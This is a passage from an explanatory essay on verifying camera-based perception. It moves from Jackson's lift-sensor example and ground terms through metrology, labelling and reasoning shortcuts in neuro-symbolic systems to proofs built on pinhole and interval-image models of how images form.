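which means that R follows logically from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift that should stop level with a floor. The machine cannot observe the position of the car. It can start and stop the motor, and it can read a sensor in the shaft. E therefore has to connect these signals to the position. It includes two facts:

- The sensor for upward travel is on when the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it.
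- If the motor stops while it is raising the car, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

S requires the machine to run the motor upwards, wait for the sensor to come on, and then stop the motor. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises 8 more inches and stops 0.25 inch below the floor. If the customer accepts an error of a quarter of an inch either way, R follows.

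This derivation doesn't show that the sensor works as described. If someone knocks its bracket so that it comes on 6 inches below the floor, the car will stop 2 inches above the floor, and the proof will still be valid. The engineer at the start of this section was therefore right that ordinary sensors never had a soundness proof.

Ordinary sensors did have a one-line soundness *assumption*. Jackson's first fact gives γ("on") as the interval from −8.25 to +0.25 inches, if we read "when" as "exactly when". The derivation needs that reading because the sensor must be off until the car reaches the lower end of the interval. A technician with a tape measure can check the assumption in an afternoon.

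The words in E need a meaning too. Some can be defined using others. Jackson notes that "uncle" and "second cousin" reduce to "male", "female" and "parent", but those three still need an explanation. He calls such basic words *ground terms*. For each one, the engineer writes an informal rule for recognising what it refers to. "Mother", for example, might mean "genetic mother", which excludes stepmothers and adoptive mothers.

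No such rule is perfect, because the physical world is not a formal system. Jackson asked only that a rule be good enough for the system that uses it. "It is a bird" may do for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution. He also advised engineers to use few ground terms, and to choose ones for things that people can recognise reliably. He rejected "flight" as a ground term for an airline system because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts, or whether two planes sharing a busy shuttle service fly one flight or two. Planes, take-offs and landings are easier to recognise, and an engineer can define a "trip" from them.

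Carelessness about ground terms can be dangerous. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not to the valve's position. Jackson thought a written rule for what "shut" meant would have made the mistake harder to make.

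### From a switch to a detector

Jackson also imagined a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request for a floor if the passenger gets out before reaching it. This requirement is easy to write formally, but no program can meet it without new equipment, because conventional lift buttons and switches do not detect who pressed what or who got out.

Today that would probably be a camera and a neural network that outputs "the person who asked for floor 5 has left". E would then need an extra line stating that whenever the network gives this output, that person has left. The new line has the same form as the line about the sensor, and the derivation of R uses it in the same way. The remaining question is what reasons anyone has to believe it.

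The reasons to trust a thermometer are familiar. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) describes one that produces a voltage. Technicians calibrate it by exposing it to a series of known temperatures and recording the voltage at each. They have physical grounds to expect the voltage to change smoothly between those points, so they can attach an uncertainty to each reading. They recalibrate it because its response drifts with age.

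| | Thermometer | Lift sensor | TaxiNet | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A temperature | On or off | Metres and degrees | A category |
| Compared with | Known temperatures | Measured positions in the shaft | Measured positions on the runway | Labels that people assign |
| Theory of what disturbs it | Good | Good | Partial, from camera geometry | Very little |

### The case for a difference of degree

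Radar is an ordinary instrument, and physicists understand very well how radio waves reflect. They could have predicted the moon's echo at the Thule station if anyone had asked, but nobody did. The same problem arises with cyclists and the metal detector at Smith's traffic light. In both cases the engineers understood the sensor but left out something that mattered, so an incomplete list of conditions is not peculiar to neural networks.

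Calibration also relies on a finite number of samples and the assumption that the future will resemble them. When a thermometer drifts, the problem is a physical version of distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the conditions in which data were gathered and the conditions of use. Paulson quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's observation that we never know the limits of an empirical law, which applies to thermometers as well.

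Some learned perception even fits the existing rules for measurement. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) conclude that the international guide laboratories use to state uncertainty applies in principle to any learned model that predicts a quantity. TaxiNet predicts two quantities, and a surveyor could measure where the aircraft really is, compare this with the network's estimates and report the errors, as a technician does for a thermometer.

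Older instruments also output categories. A laboratory that passes or fails a water sample against a mercury limit turns a measurement into one of two labels, and the guide's companion documents explain how to calculate the probability that the label is right. The lift sensor similarly turns a position into a label.

On this view, a neural network is just a sensor with large and poorly known errors, and the remedy would be more measurement. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* makes this comparison and judges that the uncertainty in a learned model is often larger than in one based on physics.

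### The case for a difference of kind

An afternoon in the lift shaft is enough for the technician to test the sensor only because the technician can ignore things that have no way of affecting it. Nobody repeats the test for each colour of lobby paint or each style of passengers' clothing. If only position matters, testing every quarter of an inch from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it takes 35 readings.

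The output of a camera and a network might depend on things like paint and hats. Suppose ten conditions could affect it, and each has ten levels worth testing. A complete check would need ten billion combinations, and nobody would know whether those were the right ten conditions. Miao and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to name the dominant ones. Bilson and colleagues point out that there is typically no theory behind the choice of inputs for a learned classifier, so there is no reason to assume that the inputs are enough to determine the category. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) connects the difficulty to developers training these models on examples instead of coding them by hand, which makes the limits of safe operation hard to find.

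More measurements do not solve this, because a sample supports conclusions about untested cases only if we assume something about how they resemble the tested ones. For the thermometer, that assumption comes from physics.

Barwise observed that approximately true axioms lead to approximately true conclusions, provided that the world is "continuous enough". Thermometers generally meet this condition, and computer programs often do not. Paulson compares testing a program to test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof can rule out such failures in a program because it can cover every input. Neural networks can also change their output abruptly after a tiny change in the image, but robustness proofs rule this out only near selected images. Engineers can trust a thermometer without a proof because it behaves smoothly, and a verified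 program because it has a proof, but they have neither reason to trust a perception network.

Miao and colleagues tested a correction for perception errors in simulated driving. They used data to learn which true states might lie behind each of a network's estimates, and had the car act on the most dangerous of those states. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system was unsafe, the correction made 33 safe. They attribute the other 12 to places where the learned sets did not match the network's actual errors. In Jackson's terms, E was false there. E described the sensor based on measurements, as it did for the lift, but the measurements did not carry over to those scenarios.

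The argument for a difference of kind is stronger, but it concerns the missing theory, not neural networks as such. Thule shows that a theory doesn't help with conditions nobody thinks to ask about, but once the engineers suspected the moon, they could use physics to predict what its echo would look like and when to expect it. When a network misreads a wet road, its designers can collect more pictures of wet roads, but they have no comparable way to work out which other surfaces will cause the same error. If someone supplied even part of such a theory, such as the geometry of how a painted line appears in a camera image, TaxiNet would be somewhat more like the thermometer.

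A pedestrian detector has a further problem that TaxiNet does not. TaxiNet estimates position in metres, which have a standard, so its errors have a size. The detector reports what metrologists call a nominal property, whose values are categories with no natural order or distance between them, such as "pedestrian" and "bicyclist". Bilson and colleagues found that the international vocabulary and guide do not define uncertainty for nominal properties, and they propose giving a probability for each category instead. That would extend the guide to detectors, but a laboratory checking the probabilities would still need to know which objects really were pedestrians. The woman in Tempe was on foot and pushing a bicycle, so whether she counts as a pedestrian depends on a rule that somebody has to choose.

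## What fixes the meaning of a perceptual symbol

To test whether a network's output is right, engineers have to compare it with a reference, called the ground truth. The reference may be a reading from an instrument or a simulator, a person's judgement, another network's output, or a set of rules the output should obey. A test shows only that the network agrees with its reference, so any mistake in the reference becomes part of what counts as right.

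### Instruments and simulators

For TaxiNet's cross-track error, the reference is a surveyor's measurement, and anyone who doubts it can measure again. Somebody has to decide which point on the aircraft to measure from, but writing that decision down settles practically every case. The instrument also has some error, which a better instrument reduces.

A simulator is even more convenient because it stores the aircraft's position and draws each image from it. An engineer can read off the exact state behind each of a million images without measuring anything.

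Neither lidar nor a simulator works as well for "pedestrian". Lidar can measure an object's height and speed, but a person has to decide which heights and speeds make something a pedestrian. A simulator stores a category with every object, but a person chose that category when building the object. A designer who adds a woman pushing a bicycle, like the victim in Tempe, may store her and the bicycle as one object or two, and may tag her as a pedestrian, a bicyclist or both. Every image of her is then labeled the same way, whatever the weather or camera angle.

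These labels are perfectly consistent because one person's decision is copied into every image. The consistency makes them look like measurements, but a network that scores 100% against them has learned that person's decision.

### Human labels

For categories, the reference is usually a label that a person gave each picture. The labellers rely on the informal recognition that Jackson wanted for ground terms. This works for most pictures, such as one of a man walking along a pavement, where few people would dispute the label.

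Now suppose the man is carrying a bicycle on his shoulder, or sitting on it at a traffic light with both feet on the ground. Two labellers can see these scenes equally well and still choose different words. A sharper picture won't resolve the difference, because they agree about what is in it.

A written rule such as "anyone with a foot on the ground is a pedestrian" would help. It covers the man carrying his bicycle and the woman in Tempe, but also the cyclist at the light, who may be riding a few seconds later. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the rest of the system uses the label. Uber's system used labels to predict where objects would go, so a sensible rule would group road users by how they might move next. Someone compiling injury statistics could reasonably use a different rule.

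So the same word may have several good rules, each with its own γ. The same network, with the same outputs, can be sound for one rule and unsound for another.

### Human performance as the standard

People can also be tested on which changes to a picture still let them recognise what is in it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into requirements that a computer can check. For example, if people can still recognise a car when there is frost on the lens, the network should too.

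Hu and colleagues first need a measure of how much a change degrades a picture. They use an existing formula that estimates how much visual information a changed picture keeps, where 1 means it is as good as the original. They subtract this score from 1 to get the *visual change*, Δ, and set Δ to 0 if people could not notice the change or if it improved the picture.

The researchers then showed about 2,000 participants pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose between "car" and "not car". The pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the researchers altered them in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 judgements. For each kind of change, the researchers estimated the value of Δ at which people began to do significantly worse.

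For frost, people's accuracy held up until Δ reached 0.84. The first requirement is therefore that a network be at least as accurate on frosted pictures with Δ up to 0.84 as on the clear originals. People mostly gave a frosted picture the same answer as the clear one until Δ reached 0.91, so the second requirement is that frost should not change the network's answers up to that point. Checking this needs no labels, because it compares the network's answers with each other.

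Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet50, a widely used network, correctly classified 99.6% of clear photographs and 99.1% of frosted ones. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, where one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. The failures did not surprise the researchers, since nobody had trained these networks on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

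The limits also depend on the pictures. For the small CIFAR-10 images, people's accuracy under frost held up only to a limit of 0.61. A carmaker would therefore have to run new experiments with pictures from its own cameras.

The participants judged only cars, but the same method could be tried on the man carrying a bicycle. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose "pedestrian" both when the picture is clear and when there is frost. The frost made no difference to them, so it should make none to the network. But the network can meet that requirement by answering "pedestrian" both times or "not a pedestrian" both times. An engineer can therefore use the experiment to determine how much frost the network should tolerate, but not whether the man counts as a pedestrian.

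Both requirements compare a network with its own performance on clear pictures, so a network that answers "car" to everything satisfies them as defined, because frost never changes its answer or its accuracy. Hu and colleagues give a small example in which a network meets the accuracy requirement by getting a third of the clear pictures and a third of the altered ones right. The requirements are a useful addition to an ordinary accuracy test, but they can't replace it, and the accuracy test needs labels.

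Most drivers might fail to see someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, and a requirement based on their performance would then allow the car to miss that person too. Hu and colleagues rightly present human performance as a minimum. A car with lidar could reasonably be required to do better.

### A second network

Xie and colleagues propose putting a trained network inside the specification. This makes the reference a mathematical object, so a solver can compare its output on every possible image with that of the network being verified.

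Xie and colleagues shrank photographs of German traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels and trained small networks to name the sign. For each of ten kinds of sign, they also trained a specification network to detect that kind alone. They then used a solver to try to prove that whenever the specification network detects a sign of kind c, the main network outputs c. The solver proved this for every pair of networks. When they tried the same claim on handwritten digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case but one, in which it ran out of time.

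The proofs about traffic signs are strong in that they cover every 16-by-16 image, including random noise. But a specification network that never detected anything would also satisfy the claim. To judge how useful a proof is, an engineer has to test the specification network on labelled photographs and measure how many real signs it detects. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the specification network "decides" the class in place of the actual label.

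Suppose a bus passes with an advertisement that shows a stop sign. Two networks trained on close-up photographs of signs may both detect a stop sign. The car would then brake in traffic, even though the proof that the networks agree is correct.

The same researchers also used a network to define which images are in scope, another part of the soundness condition that nobody can write down by hand. This network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and does so accurately only for images like those in its training data. They counted an image as normal if the rebuilt version was close to the original, then used the solver to check whether the main network classified every normal image with high confidence. The answer was no every time, for both signs and digits. But the digit counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show look like digits, while those the solver found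 without the autoencoder were often random noise.

This may be the most practical use of a second network. An engineer can look at a digit-like counterexample and judge which network misclassified it, whereas a patch of noise has no correct label.

### A probability about labels

Video systems now use much larger networks in a similar role. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers questions about long videos. In the paper's example, a man in the wilderness finds tree branches and strips off the bark, and the question is what he then uses them for.

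A language model first translates the question into three propositions (the man finds branches, he debarks them, he uses them) and a logical formula about their order. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, then gives each proposition a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each short window of the video. From these scores the system builds a Markov chain, a model with one state per window and a probability for each move between states. The program Storm then computes the probability that a run of this chain satisfies the formula.

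A simplified version shows what that probability is about. Suppose the three events get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 in three successive windows, and the chain treats the scores as independent probabilities. The probability that all three events occur in order is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

The value 0.648 is exactly right for the chain. It is also the probability that the man did these things only if scores of 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten, scores of 0.8 are correct eight times out of ten, and mistakes in one window are independent of mistakes in the next. If the man was sharpening a stick and the vision-language model wrongly labelled this as stripping bark, the calculation would still give 0.648. Storm has no access to the video, so it cannot detect the mistake.

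Some of the chain's labels don't come from the vision-language model. To save time, the system first discards frames that seem irrelevant using CLIP, a network that needs less compute and scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The chain then treats those frames as if none of the events happened in them. Liang and colleagues point out that later stages cannot recover an event lost this way. The system also copies labels from earlier frames to some frames that closely resemble them. On average, the vision-language model processed 56 windows per video instead of 268.

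On questions that require reasoning about the order of events, the system chose the right answer 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for its slower predecessor. This is weak evidence that the labels are good, because another vision-language model produces the final answer from clips that the system has selected. When the researchers kept the labelling method the same and changed only how the system selected clips, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.1%.

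Liang and colleagues write that their method preserves formal guarantees, and it does if the guarantee is about the chain. They also acknowledge that the labelling step limits performance. A better vision-language model would make the chain a better description of the video, but measuring the improvement would require comparing the model's labels with the video.

### When the symbols only have to obey the rules

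Labelling every symbol in every image is expensive, so some developers label only the final decision. They build a *neuro-symbolic predictor*, in which a network maps an image to symbols and a fixed set of rules maps the symbols to a decision. During training, they adjust the network until the rules produce the right decisions. They hope the symbols will come to mean what their names suggest, since wrong symbols should lead to wrong decisions.

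Perceptual symbols often don't have their intended meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a growing literature on *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system reaches correct decisions, consistent with the rules it was given, using symbols that mean the wrong things.

The main example in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) is a car whose only rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian and otherwise go. Suppose the network has swapped the two symbols, so that it outputs "pedestrian" for a red light and "red light" for a pedestrian. Every decision is still right, because the rule treats the two symbols alike. The paper then considers using the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. With the symbols swapped,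 the ambulance in an emergency would stop for red lights and not for pedestrians.

| In the scene | Network's output | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes |
| Red light only | "Pedestrian" | Stops | Stops needlessly |
| Pedestrian only | "Red light" | Stops | Drives on |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stops |

More data from the ordinary car would not expose the swap, because the table already contains every combination of the two symbols and that car decides correctly in all of them.

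The swap does no harm if only the ordinary car's decisions matter, and an engineer who discovered it could repair it by exchanging the names of the two outputs. But other shortcuts merge things that should be separate. For example, a network might output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and renaming the output could not recover which one was there.

The symbols also matter to anyone who uses them for another purpose. If the car stopped for a pedestrian and a passenger asked why, the answer would be "red light". If an engineer used the swapped network as a specification, in the way Xie and colleagues suggest, a proof that the car always brakes for a "pedestrian" would be a proof about red lights.

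### Counting the shortcuts

Whether the rules leave room for shortcuts is a mathematical question. Write g for the true combination of symbols in a scene, α(g) for the combination that the network outputs, and β for the rule that turns symbols into a decision. The network makes no wrong decisions in training if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The intended solution is α(g) = g. Every other α that satisfies the condition is a shortcut.

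For the car, "no red light and no pedestrian" is the only combination that leads to "go", so the network has to identify it correctly. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", so the network can map each of them to any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. The number grows fast. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, one combination out of eight leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop". Then 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings never produce a wrong decision, and only one of them is intended.

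The condition involves the rules, the data, and the mappings the network can learn. A training objective that rewards something besides correct decisions can rule out further mappings. Marconato and colleagues organise their 2026 overview around these four factors and report several theorems about them.

If different combinations of symbols lead to the same decision, and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping, then even unlimited data is not enough to identify the right symbols. A related theorem shows that the error in the symbols can be arbitrarily large even when the error in the decisions is zero.

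Any network that fits the decisions perfectly has learned the right symbols, at least for the kinds of scene in its training data, if four conditions hold. Every image must have one true combination of symbols, that combination must determine the decision, and the count of shortcuts must be zero. The system must also become less certain of its decision when the network splits its probability between two combinations that lead to different decisions.

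Consistency with rules can sometimes fix what a symbol means. In one example from the overview, a network learns to read handwritten digits only from their sums. If the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can misread 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the ambiguity. The first new sum is right only if the network reads 5 as 5, and the other sums then determine the correct readings of 4, 3 and 2.

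The car's rule is much less informative than addition. We can use the formulas in the 2023 paper to calculate how many of the 26 shortcuts different remedies would remove, assuming all four combinations occur in training and training succeeds perfectly.

| Remedy | Shortcuts left | Is the swap still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | Yes |
| Require that the image can be rebuilt from the symbols | 5 | Yes |
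| Train on the ambulance's rule as well | 3 | No |
| Label pedestrians in every training image | 3 | No |
| Label both symbols in every training image | 0 | No |
| Make each symbol depend only on its own object | 0 | No |

Rebuilding the image from the symbols (plus extra variables for style, such as lighting) prevents the network from merging different situations, but it doesn't prevent the network from swapping two symbols, because a swap keeps the situations distinct. Training on the ambulance's rule removes the swap because the rule treats the two symbols differently. In the three shortcuts that remain, the network confuses "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", two situations that lead to the same decision under both rules.

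The last remedy, which researchers call *disentanglement*, looks like the best option because it needs no extra labels. It is easy to apply to digits, where a programmer can cut the picture in two and feed each half to the network separately. A street scene can't be divided so simply. The system would have to find the traffic light and the pedestrian before it could send them to different networks, and finding them is most of the problem it was meant to solve.

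Another remedy, which Marconato and colleagues suggest, is to add a rule that a red light and a green light never appear together. A network with swapped symbols would break this rule whenever a pedestrian appeared with a green light, so training would discourage the swap. But on a real road, a camera may well see a red light for one lane and a green light for another. The rule would have to apply only to the light for the car's own lane, which is harder to recognise than a colour.

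### How often shortcuts happen

Even when shortcuts are possible, training may not find one. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does, using three well-known methods for combining neural networks with rules: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

In one task, the systems learned to add two handwritten digits from examples that covered every pair of digits. For each method, the researchers collected 30 trained systems that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog systems, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss systems and all the Logic Tensor Network systems. When the researchers made each system process the digits separately, the rate fell to zero for all three methods. The same happened in a task about whether the sum of three bits is odd or even, where shortcuts had affected every system.

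Separate processing was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In another version of the addition task, training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The Semantic Loss systems got nearly every sum right while misreading nearly every digit, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, here from 0 to 100) of 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

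No single remedy fixed this for any of the three methods. Combining some digit labels with a term that encourages the network to use all its symbols raised the digit score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for the Semantic Loss. In a separate experiment, adding a second task worked better. Systems that learned only sums scored about 0 on the digits, those that learned only products scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those that learned both scored at least 98.3 with every method.

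These are toy problems, and the researchers chose some of them because they leave room for shortcuts. The closest to a real case is BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from real driving. The system has to infer 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether the road is clear, and use rules to decide whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

| Training of DeepProbLog | F1 for actions | F1 for symbols |
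|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, and a term encouraging varied symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, symbol labels and the same term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Shortcuts don't account for all of the low symbol scores, because a system that scores 71.4 on actions also makes many ordinary mistakes. But the researchers also found that, for some actions, the system trained on actions alone gave every scene the same combination of symbols, regardless of what the scene contained. A developer who compared these systems by their action scores would choose one of the two with the worst symbol scores.

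The 2026 overview lists four remedies that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, including labels for the symbols, and none removed all the shortcuts. For a task this large, a developer might at least want to know which symbols to distrust, and one way to find out without labels is to train several networks on the same decisions and compare their symbols. If the networks stop in the same scenes but give different symbols as the reason, the rules and data don't determine what those symbols mean. Matching symbols are less informative, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

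Even the idea of a shortcut depends on a reference for which symbols are correct. The theorems assume that every image has one true combination of symbols. This is reasonable for a handwritten 7, but for a man carrying a bicycle it holds only after someone chooses a rule for "pedestrian". In BDD-OIA, the reference is a set of human annotations, and those for left turns were poor. In many scenes where a left turn was possible, annotators had marked as absent the symbols needed to infer it. Every version of DeepProbLog that the researchers trained also marked them as absent.

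## Proofs that include a model of how images are formed

Nobody could state TaxiNet's soundness condition mathematically because nobody had defined g, the part of the loop that turns a scene into an image. Defining g makes it possible to attempt a proof. Some researchers derive g from the geometry of the camera and the objects in front of it, and others train a neural network to generate the images. Either way, the theorem is about the defined g, so it applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's camera behaves like that g.

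### The pinhole camera

The usual geometric model is the pinhole camera, in which all light enters through one point and travels in straight lines to the sensor. Put the origin at the pinhole and let z be the distance straight ahead. A point at (x, y, z) then appears

u = f x / z and v = f y / z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length, here measured in pixels. An object of width W that faces the camera at distance z therefore appears fW/z pixels wide, so doubling the distance halves the width.

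A camera's *pose* is its position and orientation, given by three coordinates and three angles. To draw a flat shape from a given pose, the model rotates and shifts the shape's corners into the camera's coordinates, applies the formula to each corner, and lights every pixel inside the resulting outline. This completely defines g for a scene that contains only one flat shape of known size. Runway markings suit this model because international standards fix their shapes.

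Suppose an approaching aircraft has a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and runway markings 45 m wide span 50 pixels in the image, give or take one. The distance is then 1,000 × 45 m divided by a number between 49 and 51, which puts it between about 882 and 918 m. This calculation is a small soundness proof. The abstract state is "50 pixels wide", its γ is that interval, and the two divisions show that the true distance lies inside it.

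Suppose the markings on this runway are really 30 m wide. The true distance is then about 600 m. Every step of the proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because its premise about the width is false. The error can't be detected from the image, because markings 30 m wide at 600 m span 50 pixels, and so do markings 45 m wide at 900 m. Engineers who were unsure of the width could let W range from 30 to 45 m, which would give a distance of 588 to 918 m. That interval contains the true distance for both runways but is much less useful to a pilot.

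### From an image to a set of poses

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, do this calculation for all six numbers of the pose. Their method takes a description of the target as a set of polygons and a black-and-white image from an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. It returns a set of poses that they prove contains the true pose. The method therefore computes the γ of each image directly, whereas TaxiNet gives one estimate and its designers have to choose a γ for it. The method uses tools from neural network verification, although it contains no neural network.

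The method does most of its work before the flight. It divides all the poses it might meet into boxes, each with a range for every coordinate and angle, and renders each box as a whole. This *set-based rendering* follows the steps of ordinary rendering but uses ranges instead of single numbers. For example, it replaces the sine of an angle in the pinhole model with a straight line plus a margin of error. For any angle θ between 30 and 90 degrees, sin θ is within 0.0602 of 0.4851θ + 0.2981, with θ in radians. Each corner of the target then lands somewhere in a small region instead of at a point. The method lights every pixel that the target could cover with its corners anywhere in their regions.

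Ladner and colleagues prove that if any pose in the box would light a pixel, that pixel is also lit in the image computed for the whole box. This is the Cousots' soundness condition for a single step, F(γ(a)) ⊑ γ(F♯(a)), with the camera model as F.

When a real image arrives, the method discards every box that could not have produced it. In the runway example, the camera points at the middle of the markings, so each edge appears 24.5 to 25.5 pixels from the centre.

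| Box of distances | Where the model puts each edge (pixels from centre) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 800 m | 28.1 to 37.5 | Discard, because no pixels are lit there |
| 800 to 1,000 m | 22.5 to 28.1 | Keep |
| 1,000 to 1,200 m | 18.8 to 22.5 | Discard, because lit pixels lie further out |

The method then narrows the boxes that remain. During rendering it tracked how each corner's position depends on the pose, so it can turn a limit on a corner into a limit on the pose. Here the edge is between 24.5 and 25.5 pixels out, which narrows the box from 800–1,000 m to 882–918 m. A real target has many corners, and the true pose has to satisfy the limits from all of them.

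### Noise and missing edges

Ladner and colleagues allow for noise in real images with a *noise budget* τ, the largest number of pixels in which a real image may differ from the one the pinhole model predicts. They also assume that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edge, because event-based cameras detect edges reliably, but it may switch off pixels inside the target and switch on pixels elsewhere.

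The assumption about edges matters more than the size of the budget. Suppose the runway is 900 m away and tyre rubber hides the outer two pixels of the markings on each side. The visible markings then span 46 pixels, give or take one, so the calculated range is 957 to 1,000 m, which excludes the true distance. A budget of thousands of pixels would not help, because the problem is which pixels are missing rather than how many.

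In 100 simulated views of a runway from random poses, the method's set always contained the true pose. Ladner and colleagues then took 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign while a motion-capture system measured the camera's true pose. They empirically set the budget at 3,072 pixels, or 1% of the image. The set contained the true pose in all 138 cases.

On the raw images, the sets filled an average of 5.5% of the volume of possible poses and took 3.4 seconds to compute. Simple noise removal reduced these figures to 1.2% and 2.1 seconds. Because the volume has six dimensions, a set that filled 1.2% of it and had shrunk equally in every dimension would still cover 48% of the original range in each.

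The theorem needed no experiment, but the 138 images are evidence that its assumptions about the lens, the edges and the noise held in that laboratory. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that weather can hide a target and that someone can tamper with one. A vandal who replaced a sign with a copy two-thirds the size would cause the same error as the 30 m markings, and the method could not detect it.

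### Whole scenes and moving objects

Few things on a road are flat shapes of standard size. For richer scenes, a computer graphics renderer can serve as the image-formation model g, because it is a program with an exact definition. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues build scenes from coloured triangles and verify a drone that a neural network steers through them.

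They represent all the images the drone could receive from a region of space with one *interval image*, which stores a range for each pixel's red, green and blue values. As with the intervals in program analysis, α turns a set of images into an interval image, and γ returns every image that fits those ranges.

The difficult part is deciding which triangle is in front. In an example from Habeeb and colleagues, a red triangle and a green one stand before a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle is always visible at a depth between 10 and 10.5, and the green one is never nearer than 20, so the pixel is certainly red. The red triangle covers another pixel from some positions but not from others. That pixel could be red, green or white, so its ranges must include all three colours. They prove that the interval image covers every image the renderer could produce from the region.

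A network verifier then works out which directions the network could choose for any image in these ranges. The method uses those directions to compute where the drone could go next, and repeats the process until the drone reaches its target. If a possible path hits a triangle, the method traces the collision back and splits the region to check whether a real path leads there. The theorem therefore covers the network and the whole loop, unlike the pose sets of Ladner and colleagues.

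An older method divided space into regions from which the camera would receive the same image. In a scene with 5,187 edges, it needed more than nine hours to find some of those regions for the starting area alone. Computing the interval image for that area took three minutes. Even so, verifying 10.5 m of flight through a model of London streets with 68,400 edges took 82 hours, and five runs over longer distances gave no answer in 20 hours.

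The London model came from OpenStreetMap, so a surveyor could compare its buildings with the real ones. But the proof also requires that nothing in the scene moves, that colours never change with the light and that the camera always faces the same way. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which most behaviour that was safe in simulation remained safe in reality. This is a good reason to use simulation for finding faults, but the proof needs a premise about every image, which these tests do not establish.

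Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, let objects move separately. They cut a picture into its parts, work out how each part moves with the state, and put the parts back together. One example is a robot arm with two links. The first link turns about a fixed point, and the second turns about its own joint while the end of the first carries it along.

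For each pixel, the method computes an upper and a lower limit, both linear formulas in quantities such as the angle of a link. An interval image would record only that a pixel may be light or dark. The formulas also preserve some of the relationship between pixels, such as the pixels above a link brightening as those below it darken. This makes it easier to show that the controller will respond sensibly. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, computing the limits took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the task.

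Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulated control problems. A program draws every image in these problems, and anyone can read that program, so there is almost no gap between the model and the world. They note that real-world use would need further guarantees about the step from simulation to reality.

### A network with an error bound

The methods so far either compute poses without a network or verify a network that is already trained. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use the pinhole model to train a pose-estimating network and then to bound its error. Their renderer has the layered form of a neural network, but they calculate its parameters from the camera and the target instead of learning them.

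They test the trained network on a grid of poses and extend the result to the poses in between. Their bound on the error is

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid's spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change as the image changes. For a slow-vehicle sign, Santa Cruz and colleagues used 1.58 million grid poses and found ε = 375.4 mm. With η = 50 mm, δ = 0, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.1651, the bound is 433.7 mm. This is loose for a sign between 350 and 1,500 mm away, and the typical error in simulation was 57 mm.

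Two of these inputs are doubtful. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to 0 because no two poses on the grid produced the same image. But they also point out that poses less than a pixel apart must sometimes produce the same image, so δ cannot be 0 over the whole range.

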